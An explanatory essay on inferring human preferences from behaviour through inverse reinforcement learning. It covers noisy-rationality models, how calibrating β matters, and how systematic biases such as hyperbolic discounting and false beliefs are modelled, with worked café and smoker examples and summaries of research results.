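# Inferring human preferences when people are irrational or distrust the machine

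## How a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Engineers use it when a machine must act on someone's preferences and nobody can write those preferences down. Driving is the usual example. A good driver weighs speed against safety, comfort and much else, and Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that the exact trade-off may be hard to specify. In machine learning, reward inference is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function.

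To infer what a person wants from what the person does, a machine needs a theory of how wants produce actions. A man who walks past a bakery may dislike bread, may not have noticed the bakery, or may have started a diet that he will abandon tomorrow. Most methods handle this ambiguity by assuming that people choose roughly what is best for them, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic errors, and their opinion of the machine watching or advising them sometimes affects how they act. Researchers disagree about what to assume instead and how much the choice of assumption matters.

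### States, actions and values

Most of this work describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice. Take Anna, who leaves her office to buy coffee. The states are the places she can be: the office, the street corner, a side street, café A and café B. The actions are the moves she can make from each place, and each move has a probability of taking her to each of the other states. Each state has a reward for her, say 10 at café A, 8 at café B and 0 everywhere else. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces a reward for every step she has to wait for it.

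A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes, or with what probability, in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that Anna can expect from there if she chooses as well as possible. Her Q-value, Q(s,a), is the same total on the condition that she takes action a first:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V(s′)

Here T(s,a,s′) is the chance that action a takes her from s to s′, and the sum is over every state s′ she might reach. A perfect chooser always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

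From the corner, café B is one step away and café A is two. With γ = 0.9, the move towards B has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the move towards A has one of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so Anna walks to A. If she were less patient, with γ = 0.7, the values would be 5.6 for B and 4.9 for A, and she would choose B. She would also choose B if γ were still 0.9 but A had a one in five chance of being shut, leaving her without coffee. The Q-value of the move towards A would then be 6.48, although she would still like A better. An observer who sees her in café B therefore learns little about her tastes without some idea of her patience, the street map and her beliefs about opening hours. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that covers both economics and machine learning, notes that economists often treat the discount factor as known and assume that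 people's beliefs match the real odds. The survey calls the second assumption strong.

### Why infer a reward function at all

A machine could instead use imitation learning, which copies what Anna does in each state without inferring why. That works while the streets stay as they are. If café A closes for good, a machine that copies her will still go there, whereas one with her reward function can compute a new route. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards are preferable mainly because they describe a task more concisely and robustly than a policy does, and carry over to changed surroundings.

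Economists want reward functions for the same purpose. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that economists could not predict the effect of a lower one from past behaviour alone. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what those owners would do under different taxes. The largest published application they know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps. It has 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

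Another reason to infer Anna's reward function rather than copy her policy is that a copy would include her mistakes. If she turns the wrong way whenever her phone rings, so will the copy. A machine that inferred her reward function could do better for her than she does for herself, but only if it attributed the wrong turns to distraction rather than to a preference for the wrong street.

### Bayes' rule and the assumption of rationality

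Ramachandran and Amir treated the person's actions as evidence about the reward function, to be weighed by Bayes' rule. Write D for the observed states and actions and R for a candidate reward function. Then

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) P(R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one computes the right-hand side for every candidate reward function and rescales the results to sum to 1. The prior, P(R), is how plausible the candidate R was before anyone watched the person. It can be the same for every candidate, or it can favour reward functions that give most states zero reward, or ones that give a few goal states a large reward. The likelihood, P(D|R), is the probability that a person with reward function R would have done what this person did.

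The likelihood, P(D|R), depends on an assumption about how rational people are. To compute it, we have to predict what Anna would do if R were what she wanted. This requires a model of her planner, the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into a policy. If we assume the planner is perfect, P(D|R) is zero for every reward function under which even one of her observed moves was suboptimal, so a single mistake made while distracted is enough to permanently rule out her true reward function.

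Ramachandran and Amir used a more forgiving planner, the softmax:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b))

The sum runs over all the actions b open to the person in state s and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the formula can be shortened to P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)). Better actions are more likely, but even bad ones are possible. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. This assumption is called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality after the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which has the same formula.

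Suppose the two cafés are equally far away and the machine considers only two hypotheses, that A is better for Anna by 1 or that B is better by 1, which start out equally probable. Anna picks A. At β = 1, a person who prefers A by 1 picks it with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and a person who prefers B by 1 picks A with probability 0.27. Because the two hypotheses started out equally probable, the probability that Anna prefers A is now 0.73. At β = 3 it would be 0.95, and at β = 0 it would stay at 0.5, because the choices of someone who picks at random are unrelated to that person's preferences.

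The same observation therefore supports different conclusions depending on how rational the observer assumes the person is. Three independent visits to A at β = 1 raise the probability to 0.95, the same as one visit at β = 3. An observer who sets β at 3 for a person whose true coefficient is 1 will be 95 per cent sure after one visit, when the evidence warrants only 73 per cent.

Ramachandran and Amir had to make two assumptions about the person to multiply the probabilities of separate choices in this way. The first is that the person is trying to maximise reward and is not, for instance, trying things out to see what they are like. The second is that the person's policy stays fixed over time, whatever has happened before. Somebody new to the neighbourhood violates both assumptions, because they try things out and change their choices as they learn.

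The softmax has a second justification, older than its use in machine learning, which assumes that people make no mistakes. McFadden in 1973, for single choices, and Rust in 1987, for sequences of them, supposed that people choose perfectly but have passing reasons that an observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that if these hidden reasons follow a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the observed choices follow the softmax formula exactly. The two justifications lead to the same mathematics but may differ in practice. If Anna went to B on Tuesday because she felt like a pastry, a machine that treats the visit as a mistake could wrongly steer her back to A.

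### Where the methods came from

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem for Markov decision processes and gave the first algorithms for it. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Many reward functions fit any one policy, so they proposed choosing one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

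Ramachandran and Amir assigned a probability to every candidate reward function instead of picking one, and they no longer required the person to be infallible. They tested the method on simulated choosers whose rewards they knew, in random decision processes of 10 to 1,000 states. One kind of chooser had learned by trial and error and stopped short of the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. Neither kind of chooser followed the softmax formula that the method assumes, so the result is some evidence that the method tolerates a wrong model of how the chooser decides. But the flaws were mild, since the learner came reasonably close to the best policy and the planner's horizon fell only slightly short of what the task required.

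A year later, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) moved the randomness from single actions to whole paths. They objected that a step-by-step softmax can favour one path over others that are equally good. For example, if three equally good routes join two points and two of them share their first turn, a step-by-step chooser splits evenly at the first junction. It therefore takes the lone route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, though the lone route is no better. Ziebart and colleagues instead made the probability of a path depend only on its total reward, so each route gets a third. Among all the distributions that match the observed behaviour on average, theirs has the maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond what the data require.

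One test of the path model used GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. Given where a trip began and ended, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8 per cent of the distance on average. The step-by-step softmax managed 77.3 per cent, and simply predicting the fastest route managed 72.4 per cent. Learning what drivers care about therefore helped much more than refining the form of the noise. The test measured only prediction, since nobody knew the drivers' true preferences.

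Cognitive scientists arrived at much the same mathematics while studying how people interpret each other. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that when we see someone act, we expect them to plan approximately rationally for their goals given what they believe, and we reason backwards to the goal. This computation, called Bayesian inverse planning, estimates how probable each possible goal or reward is, given the actions and an assumed planner. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a softmax planner to model how people guess a character's goal from a single still picture, and the model's guesses correlated well with those of human viewers. These results show how people interpret actions, but they don't prove that people act nearly rationally. A machine built to interpret people as we do would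 presumably make the same mistakes.

### Ambiguity that remains with a perfect chooser

Ng and Russell's difficulty remains even when the person makes no mistakes. A reward function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Doubling all of Anna's rewards would not change what she does. Ordinary demonstrations can be ambiguous too. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a person who shows a robot how to set a table by putting a vase in the middle. The person may want the vase in the middle, may be happy with it anywhere on the table, or may want it above a cup.

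Some of this ambiguity has an exact form. Choose any number h(s) for each state and define a new reward, now attached to actions as well as states:

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) h(s′) − h(s)

R′ and R produce the same policy, so a machine cannot tell the two reward functions apart by watching Anna on these streets, however long it watches. Suppose h is 5 at the street corner and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Under R′, Anna earns an extra 4.5 for setting out from the office and loses 5 for leaving the corner. She leaves the corner one step later, so the loss is discounted to 4.5 and cancels the gain.

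Anna's real reward function and R′ imply different behaviour once the streets change. Suppose that roadworks now turn everyone back to the office before the corner, and that the office has a coffee machine worth 1 to Anna. Her real reward function implies that she should use the machine, but R′ implies that she should keep walking towards the barrier, since every attempt earns 4.5 and she never reaches the corner, where she would lose the 4.5 again. Rawat and Rust point out that reward functions that no observation can separate in one environment may imply different behaviour in another. This weakens the argument for inferring rewards, which was that they carry over to new surroundings. More varied evidence helps, and Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, under the softmax model, watching a person in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant.

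A little noise in a person's choices can help a machine infer their preferences. A perfect chooser reveals only that A is better than B, but someone who follows the softmax with a known β also reveals by how much, because the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice frequencies equals β times the gap in Q-values. Not knowing how the person errs, however, adds a further and worse ambiguity to the ordinary kind.

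### Three ways of falling short

People depart from perfect choice in at least three ways, and these call for different remedies.

The softmax was designed to handle random errors. Anna, thinking about a meeting, turns left instead of right one day and makes the opposite mistake on another. Because her mistakes don't consistently favor one direction, they tend to average out over many trips.

Systematic errors bias a person's choices in the same direction each time. Anna may wrongly believe that café A is shut on Mondays, or she may always give in to whichever café is nearer and regret it afterwards. Watching her for longer does not correct for the error, and an observer who allows only for random slips will grow more certain each Monday that she prefers B.

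A person's behaviour can also depend on her opinion of the machine. Suppose an app recommends café A. Last week she followed its advice and found the door locked. Today the advice is sound and A is the café she wants, but she goes to B because she distrusts the app. Her choice now depends on her trust in the app as well as her preference between the cafés, and her response to the same advice will change as the app's record improves or worsens. This breaks the assumption that she follows a fixed policy, unless the model includes her trust in the app as part of her state.

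## The case for treating human error as random noise

Random error is the easiest kind of human error to model, and most methods of reward inference model nothing else. Noisy rationality adds a single number, β, to a model of perfectly rational choice. A machine that can already compute Q-values only has to exponentiate and rescale them to get choice probabilities. The method also tolerates occasional mistakes by the person.

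The softmax also has a theoretical justification. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derived it from the assumption that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Of all the distributions over choices consistent with this, the softmax has the most entropy and so assumes the least. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. The softmax is therefore a sensible belief for an observer who knows how badly a person chooses but not in what way. The argument is weaker if the observer knows something about the person's errors, for example that they come from impatience.

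### One formula for many kinds of evidence

People reveal what they want by more than demonstrations. They compare two options, push a robot's arm aside, give instructions or reach for the off switch. Jeon and colleagues treat each of these as a choice from a set C of options, which the person may see laid out or may only have in mind. A grounding function ψ translates every option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score behaviour but cannot score a shove or a sentence. The probability that the person picks option c is then

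P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

where r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for.

Suppose a cleaning robot with muddy wheels is heading for a rug, and its owner can switch it off or do nothing. Switching it off stands for the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the path across the rug. If standing still is worth 0 to the owner and crossing the rug is worth −2, the formula gives a 0.88 probability of switching off at β = 1. If crossing the rug is worth +2, because the owner only wants the cleaning finished, the probability is 0.12. Seeing the owner switch the robot off therefore multiplies the odds that the owner minds about the rug by about seven.

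The same method handles the other kinds of feedback. A push on the robot's arm stands for a smoothly bent version of its path, and "avoid the rug" stands for all the paths that miss the rug. Even an untrodden carpet is evidence, since people must have been walking around it. The machine combines different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, each calculated with its own β. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applied this method to six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings and descriptions.

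Comparisons are the simplest case, because there are only two options:

P(A over B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Developers have also used it to train language models on human judgements, so noisy rationality matters well beyond robots and taxi routes. A rater picks one of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts a reward model until its scores make the raters' picks as probable as possible. The Bradley-Terry model treats each pick as evidence that the answer is better, and any mistake as random. If raters tended to pick confident answers even when those answers were wrong, the reward model would learn to score confidence as something people want.

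Jeon and colleagues point out that their scheme is risky when the options exist only in the person's mind, because the machine has to guess what they were and may guess wrongly. For example, if a robot assumes that its owner chose to leave it running when the owner was out of the room, it will conclude that the owner approved of what it was doing.

### What a wrong β costs

The formula works for any β, so researchers have to choose a value. They have often left β out, which is the same as setting it to 1, or used a single value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether the choice of β matters.

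Their simulated people moved across a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles towards a goal in one corner, and a reward function gave each of the four colours a value. The people could demonstrate a path, compare two paths, or stop a robot partway along one. In a calibration phase, the machine received five responses to each of four reward functions it had been given, and picked the β that made those responses most probable. It then received five responses to a reward function it had not been given. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 if the machine then earns as much as it would with the true reward function and 1 if it does no better than acting at random.

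When the simulated people followed the softmax, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. The default of 1 did much worse if the people were very noisy. Setting β too high did serious damage, while setting it too low did little. Suppose Anna likes café A better by 1 and goes to B by mistake. Her visit multiplies the observer's odds against her true preference by e^β, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5. An observer who sets β too low just learns slowly. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, no reward function fits the choices better than the true one, whatever positive β the observer assumes. They advise choosing a low β when in doubt.

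The simulations also included people whose errors were systematic. Myopic people discounted the future too heavily, people with an "extremal" bias attended to the most intense moments of a path and neglected the rest, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. None of them followed the softmax at any β. Fitting β still reduced regret for the myopic and extremal biases, but it had no effect for optimism. When the simulated people were both myopic and extremal, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases.

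This may be the best evidence in favour of noisy rationality. The machine's model of human error was wrong, but allowing for large errors recovered most of the loss. However, the margins of error on the last two figures are as large as the gap between them, and in the tests with a single bias the fitted β often did much worse than the exact model. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β failed when all the candidate reward functions explained the biased behaviour about equally well. No value of β can then help a machine choose between them.

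Calibrating β is also difficult in practice. Because β multiplies the reward, choices alone reveal only the product of the two. The experimenters solved this problem by setting the reward themselves, which is easy in a game where the screen can display what each colour is worth. They concede that outside a game, it may be hard to make someone want a particular thing for the length of a calibration session.

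### When a comparison tells more than a demonstration

One person may need a different β for demonstrations than for comparisons, because demonstrating a task takes skill while comparing two attempts takes only judgement. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven human players in the same grid world. The players steered with arrow keys at six steps a second and kept sliding in the last direction if they pressed nothing. They had no time limit for comparisons. Each player gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The machine calibrated β on four of the reward functions and inferred the fifth.

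Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which the players got nearly all right. The clearest gain (p = 0.0001) came when the machine could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The sample was small, with only seven people playing one game. The researchers had also told the players what to want, so the errors were probably more often slips of the hand than confusion about preferences.

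The kind of feedback a machine should ask for depends partly on how accurate the person is. A demonstration is a choice among every possible path, so it can reveal more than a comparison between two, but in simulations by Ghosal and colleagues it did so only when β was high, meaning the person chose accurately. When β was low, comparisons revealed more, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A very noisy demonstrator wanders over many paths, most of which reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison can limit the person to two paths that differ on exactly the point in doubt. The machine must know which point that is, because asking someone to choose between two paths they value equally wastes a question.

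Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful at the start and comparisons were most useful later, for fine adjustments. Other researchers built that order into their methods by hand. The newer results suggest that the order should depend on the person, and that a machine learning from a clumsy demonstrator may do better by asking for comparisons from the start.

### A separate β for each thing a person cares about

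A single β for all demonstrations assumes that people are equally careful about everything. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, relaxed this by letting β vary from state to state. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, let it vary between features, the separate aspects of behaviour that a person may care about. They imagine someone guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the arm passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. Write θᵢ for how much the person cares about feature i, and φᵢ(τ) for the amount of that feature along a path τ. The probability of demonstrating τ is

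P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

The laptop's θ is 0 if the person does not care about it, and its β is 0 if the person cares but was not paying attention. The product of θ and β is 0 in both cases and the model predicts the same paths, so the robot cannot distinguish indifference from inattention by watching more demonstrations of the same kind.

In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, names the one it is uncertain about, and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the named feature a high β and the others a low one. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations. The researchers tuned the high and low values on simulated people, so the method does not measure how attentive a particular person is.

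Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. All knew the four aims, which were to keep the mug upright, near the table, away from electronics and away from people. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the extra demonstrations improved the learned behaviour by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst path to the best. The extra demonstrations made the behaviour worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed its own attempt.

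The improvement seems to come mainly from the algorithm having information about what people were attending to, which was available only because the robot had directed their attention. Without the separate weights, demonstrations given after the robot had named a feature also made results worse, by 0.017. With the weights applied in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The study also made the robot's task easier by having it always name the right feature.

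### The smoker who wants to quit

All these versions of the model assume that people are more likely to choose a better option than a worse one. Suppose a person who wants to quit smoking smokes on each of five days. An observer starts out giving equal odds to two hypotheses, that smoking is better for this person by 1 and that not smoking is better by 1. At β = 1, each day of smoking multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by e, or about 2.7. After five days the odds are 148 to 1, and the observer is 99.3 per cent sure that the person prefers to smoke.

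The observer might suspect that people are unreliable about cigarettes and lower β to 0.2. Each day then multiplies the odds by only 1.22, and after five days the probability that the person prefers to smoke is 0.73. But this only delays the wrong conclusion, and after 25 days the observer is again 99.3 per cent sure.

The logarithm of the odds is β times the difference between the number of days the person smoked and the number they did not. For any positive β, the observer ends up believing that the person prefers whatever they do more often. This is a reasonable way to infer which café someone prefers, but it fails for the habits people most want to break, because those are usually the ones they give in to often.

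Calibrating β does not help much. Suppose the observer already knows that the person wants to quit, and fits β to the five days. A higher β makes each cigarette less probable, so the best-fitting value is 0, at which the observer learns nothing from the smoking. This avoids a false conclusion but does not reveal that the person wants to quit. If the observer instead fits β to the person's lunch choices, which usually match what they want, β will be high, and the cigarettes will look like strong evidence that the person prefers to smoke. A negative β would reverse the conclusion, but it would also imply that the person tends to choose the worse option in everything.

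Some smokers who talk about quitting may in fact prefer to smoke, while others give in to temptation. Under the noise model, we would conclude that both kinds prefer smoking, so that conclusion is no evidence of which kind a particular smoker is. Telling them apart requires other evidence or an explicit model of temptation. In the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, biased people's preferences were presumably easier to infer because the biases distorted their behaviour without usually turning it against those preferences.

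### Options that are nearly the same

Some of the softmax's faults can be repaired while keeping most of the model intact. One fault is that it counts nearly identical options separately. If two equally good paths lead round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, the softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more paths are added on the right that hardly differ from the first, the probability of going left falls to 0.25, although the person's real choice is still between left and right. Ziebart and colleagues wanted three equally good routes to get a third each, which makes sense for three different routes but not if two of them are opposite pavements of the same street.

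Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, corrected for this by dividing each path's weight by its similarity to all the available paths:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ,ξ′)

Here s(ξ,ξ′) measures how similar the features of paths ξ and ξ′ are, and the sum runs over every path ξ′. A cluster of near-duplicate paths then counts as roughly one option.

An online experiment compared the predictions of the softmax model and LESS. When people chose between one path on each side of an obstacle, 47.5 per cent went left. When a separate group of 37 people had one path on the left and three on the right, 41 per cent still went left. Based on the first group's choices, the softmax predicted that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. The result differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction, although with so small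 a group, other models could fit equally well.

The correction also changes what a machine infers. With the softmax, the machine learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible paths and too much from one that resembles few. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm and inferred each person's preferences several times, using a different random sample of alternative paths each time. In the task of keeping coffee away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the softmax with samples of up to 100 paths, but not with 300 or 1,000. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the softmax was more consistent. LESS also depends on which features an engineer chooses for measuring similarity. It doesn't help with the smoker, because with only two options the similarity terms are equal and cancel, leaving the ordinary softmax.

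### Errors that repeat

The softmax also treats every choice as independent of the person's earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but for four days the person takes route A. If the observer already knows that the person wants a short walk, the softmax still predicts route B on the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first, whereas most of us would expect route A.

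Their solution is to apply the softmax once, to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that a person can expect from following policy π. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, but a person who has a slightly bad policy keeps it. After four days on route A, the policies that take route A have become the most probable, and the model predicts A for the fifth day.

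Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens they studied, the softmax model predicted players' next moves no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate recordings of other people playing in the same kitchens, though it needed no such recordings and adapted to each player within a single game of less than three minutes. When paired with a simulated human, robots trained with partners drawn from the policy model also scored higher than robots trained with softmax partners. Giving the policy-model robots a memory of their partner's earlier moves made little difference, which is surprising because the model's main advantage is that it uses earlier moves to predict later ones.

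The game defines what the players want, so the reward was known in these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot infer an unknown one. They expect their model to infer rewards better than the softmax, but they left testing this to future work.

The smoker example suggests how much this might help. Suppose the only possible policies are always to smoke and never to smoke. The observer then learns the person's policy from the first cigarette and nothing more from the next four. Unlike the ordinary softmax observer, it does not become more certain every day. But the model still wrongly treats the first cigarette as evidence that the person prefers to smoke, because it assumes that people are more likely to have policies that suit them.

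## The case for modelling known biases and false beliefs

The noise model fails for the smoker because the smoker makes the same error every day. Repeated errors are easier to describe than varying ones, and psychologists and economists have written several of them down as formulas. A designer can put such a formula into the machine's model of the person, and the machine can then infer the strength of the bias and the person's preferences together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for plans that people make and then abandon.

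### Plans that reverse themselves

Someone with a constant discount factor γ may be very impatient, but the passage of time alone never changes their mind. Suppose they choose between $100 on one day and $110 on the next. They take the $110 if 110γ is more than 100, whether the first day is today or a month away, because the longer wait reduces the value of both sums by the same factor.

Hyperbolic discounting instead multiplies a reward that is d days away by

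1 / (1 + kd)

where k is the strength of the discounting. At k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. Asked about next month, the same person prefers to wait, because $100 after 30 days is worth 100/31, or 3.23, and $110 after 31 days is worth 110/32, or 3.44. When the 30th day comes, the choice is between 100 and 55 again and the person takes the smaller sum.

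How people respond to such a reversal depends on whether they expect it. A naive planner assumes that their future self will rank the options as they do now, while a sophisticated planner predicts the change and plans around it. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two characters, Alice and Beth, who have similar preferences and walk through a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting at first and regretted afterwards.

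Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, for a total of 4, and the café is worth 4 on arrival and 4 a step later, for a total of 8. The café is two steps beyond a donut store on the same street, and the discount rate k is 1 per step. Eight steps before the donut store, the discounted values are 10/9 − 6/10, or 0.51, for the donut and 4/11 + 4/12, or 0.70, for the café, so Alice, who is naive, sets out for the café. One step from the donut store, the values are 3.0 for the donut and 1.8 for the café, so she goes into the donut store.

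Beth is sophisticated, so she knows that she would end up with a donut on this street and can't get the 0.70. A detour that avoids the donut store adds two steps and makes the café worth 0.59. This is more than 0.51, so she takes the detour.

An observer who allows only for random mistakes misreads both Alice and Beth. To this observer, Beth appears to have lost her way and Alice appears to like donuts. But in the grid used by Evans and colleagues, Alice passed up a chance to go to a nearer branch, which someone who simply wanted a donut would have chosen.

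### Inferring the bias together with the preference

Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule as before, but each hypothesis now describes a whole person, with a reward function, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), a value of k and a rationality coefficient β. The computer goes through every combination of these on a grid of possible values. For each combination, it works out how such a person would plan, including what they would expect their future self to do, and how much they would value each option. The softmax turns those values into choice probabilities, and Bayes' rule uses these to give the probability of the combination. The probability that the person prefers the café is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations in which they do.

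If the observer knows that Alice is well informed, her walk means either that β is very low and she is wandering, or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut store, or she would not have set out for the café, but not very much more, or she would have resisted the temptation. In that case, the observer can infer from one walk that the difference between the two rewards lies within a narrow range.

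Beth's walk has more possible explanations when the observer does not know what she knows. In one version, the noodle shop on her route is closed. She may have been avoiding the donut store, or she may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and carried on to the café. The model keeps both possibilities and links Beth's likely preferences to her beliefs. She probably likes noodles a lot if she firmly believed the noodle shop was open, but if she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence about whether she likes them.

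In a third example, the same person makes three trips, ending at the donut store twice and reaching the café once by the long detour. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. This probability rises if the observer starts out more confident that the person is not choosing at random. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and must treat the detour as noise.

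The detour is hard to explain unless the person expected to be tempted. The same kind of evidence would help with the smoker. Suppose one hypothesis is that the person wants to smoke, and the other is that they want to quit but give in whenever a cigarette is within reach. If both give a 0.73 probability of smoking on any day, five days of smoking leave the odds even, and another month of smoking would too. Then one morning the person deliberately leaves the cigarettes at home. If the probability of that is 0.27 for someone who wants to smoke and 0.73 for someone who wants to quit, the odds move to 2.7 to 1 in favour of wanting to quit.

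The model treats the undiscounted rewards as what the person wants and the discounting as a mistake, a choice by Evans and colleagues that behaviour cannot justify. Someone who gives Alice's preference at the door of the donut store as much weight as her preference at the start of the walk would not accept the inference that she prefers the café.

### Comparing the model with human judges

Nobody can check the true preferences of a character in a grid, so Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw the same conclusions as the model. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips suggesting that Alice or Beth liked the café, then saw her walk and rated four explanations for it. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. They gave lower ratings to a taste for variety and a simple preference for donuts or long walks.

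In the second experiment, people saw no earlier trips and were not told what the character knew. Thirty-one people explained a version of Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, in their own words. The model could express all but a few of these explanations. The model and the people ranked the same three kinds of explanation as most plausible, and both rated false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and said which restaurant the character preferred. Fifty-four per cent chose the café, close to the model's 59 per cent.

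That last figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. It shows that people do not just count visits, since nearly everyone would then have picked the donut store, but it is weak evidence that they infer a preference for the café despite the visits to the donut store. All three experiments also measure agreement with human judges rather than accuracy, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

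### Telling wants from beliefs

Beth's noodles illustrate a general difficulty. With γ = 0.9, Anna's Q-value for walking to café A, two steps away, is 0.81 times the value she places on the café times the probability she assigns to its being open. The result is 6.48 if she values the café at 8 and is sure it is open, but also if she values it at 10 and thinks there is an 80% chance it is open. She behaves the same way in both cases, so her choice reveals only the product of the value and the probability.

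Economists face the same difficulty whenever they estimate preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust describe the goal of the economic work as inverting an observed policy to recover the discount factor, the reward function and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. Economists usually assume that beliefs match the real odds, which removes one unknown so that they can estimate another. For Anna, this means looking up how often café A is open and dividing by that figure. If she is wrong about the opening hours, her whole mistake ends up in the estimate of how much she likes the café.

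The division also works in the other direction. An observer who already knows what Anna wants can learn from her choices what she believes.

### Correcting for a wrong idea of the controls

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applies this second approach to people who steer a machine they do not fully understand. A driver who brakes too late on ice may want to stop at the junction, and would have stopped if the road had been as the driver believed. Such a user's actions are nearly optimal for the believed dynamics, the rules by which the user thinks actions lead from one state to the next, but poor for the real ones.

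An observer can learn the real dynamics by recording what follows each action, but that record doesn't show what the user expected to happen. Reddy and colleagues therefore gave the user tasks with known rewards and searched for the dynamics that would have made the user's actions sensible. For each candidate, the Q-values must satisfy the usual equation with the believed probabilities in place of the true ones, T(s,a,s′), and the softmax then gives the probability of each recorded action. The algorithm searches for the beliefs that make the full record of actions most probable.

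A single task is not enough to infer the user's beliefs about the controls, because a belief that every move leads straight to the target can explain almost anything the user does. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different targets and required one set of beliefs to fit them all. In some tests they also assumed that the user had only mixed up the effects of the real controls, which ruled out beliefs in impossible moves.

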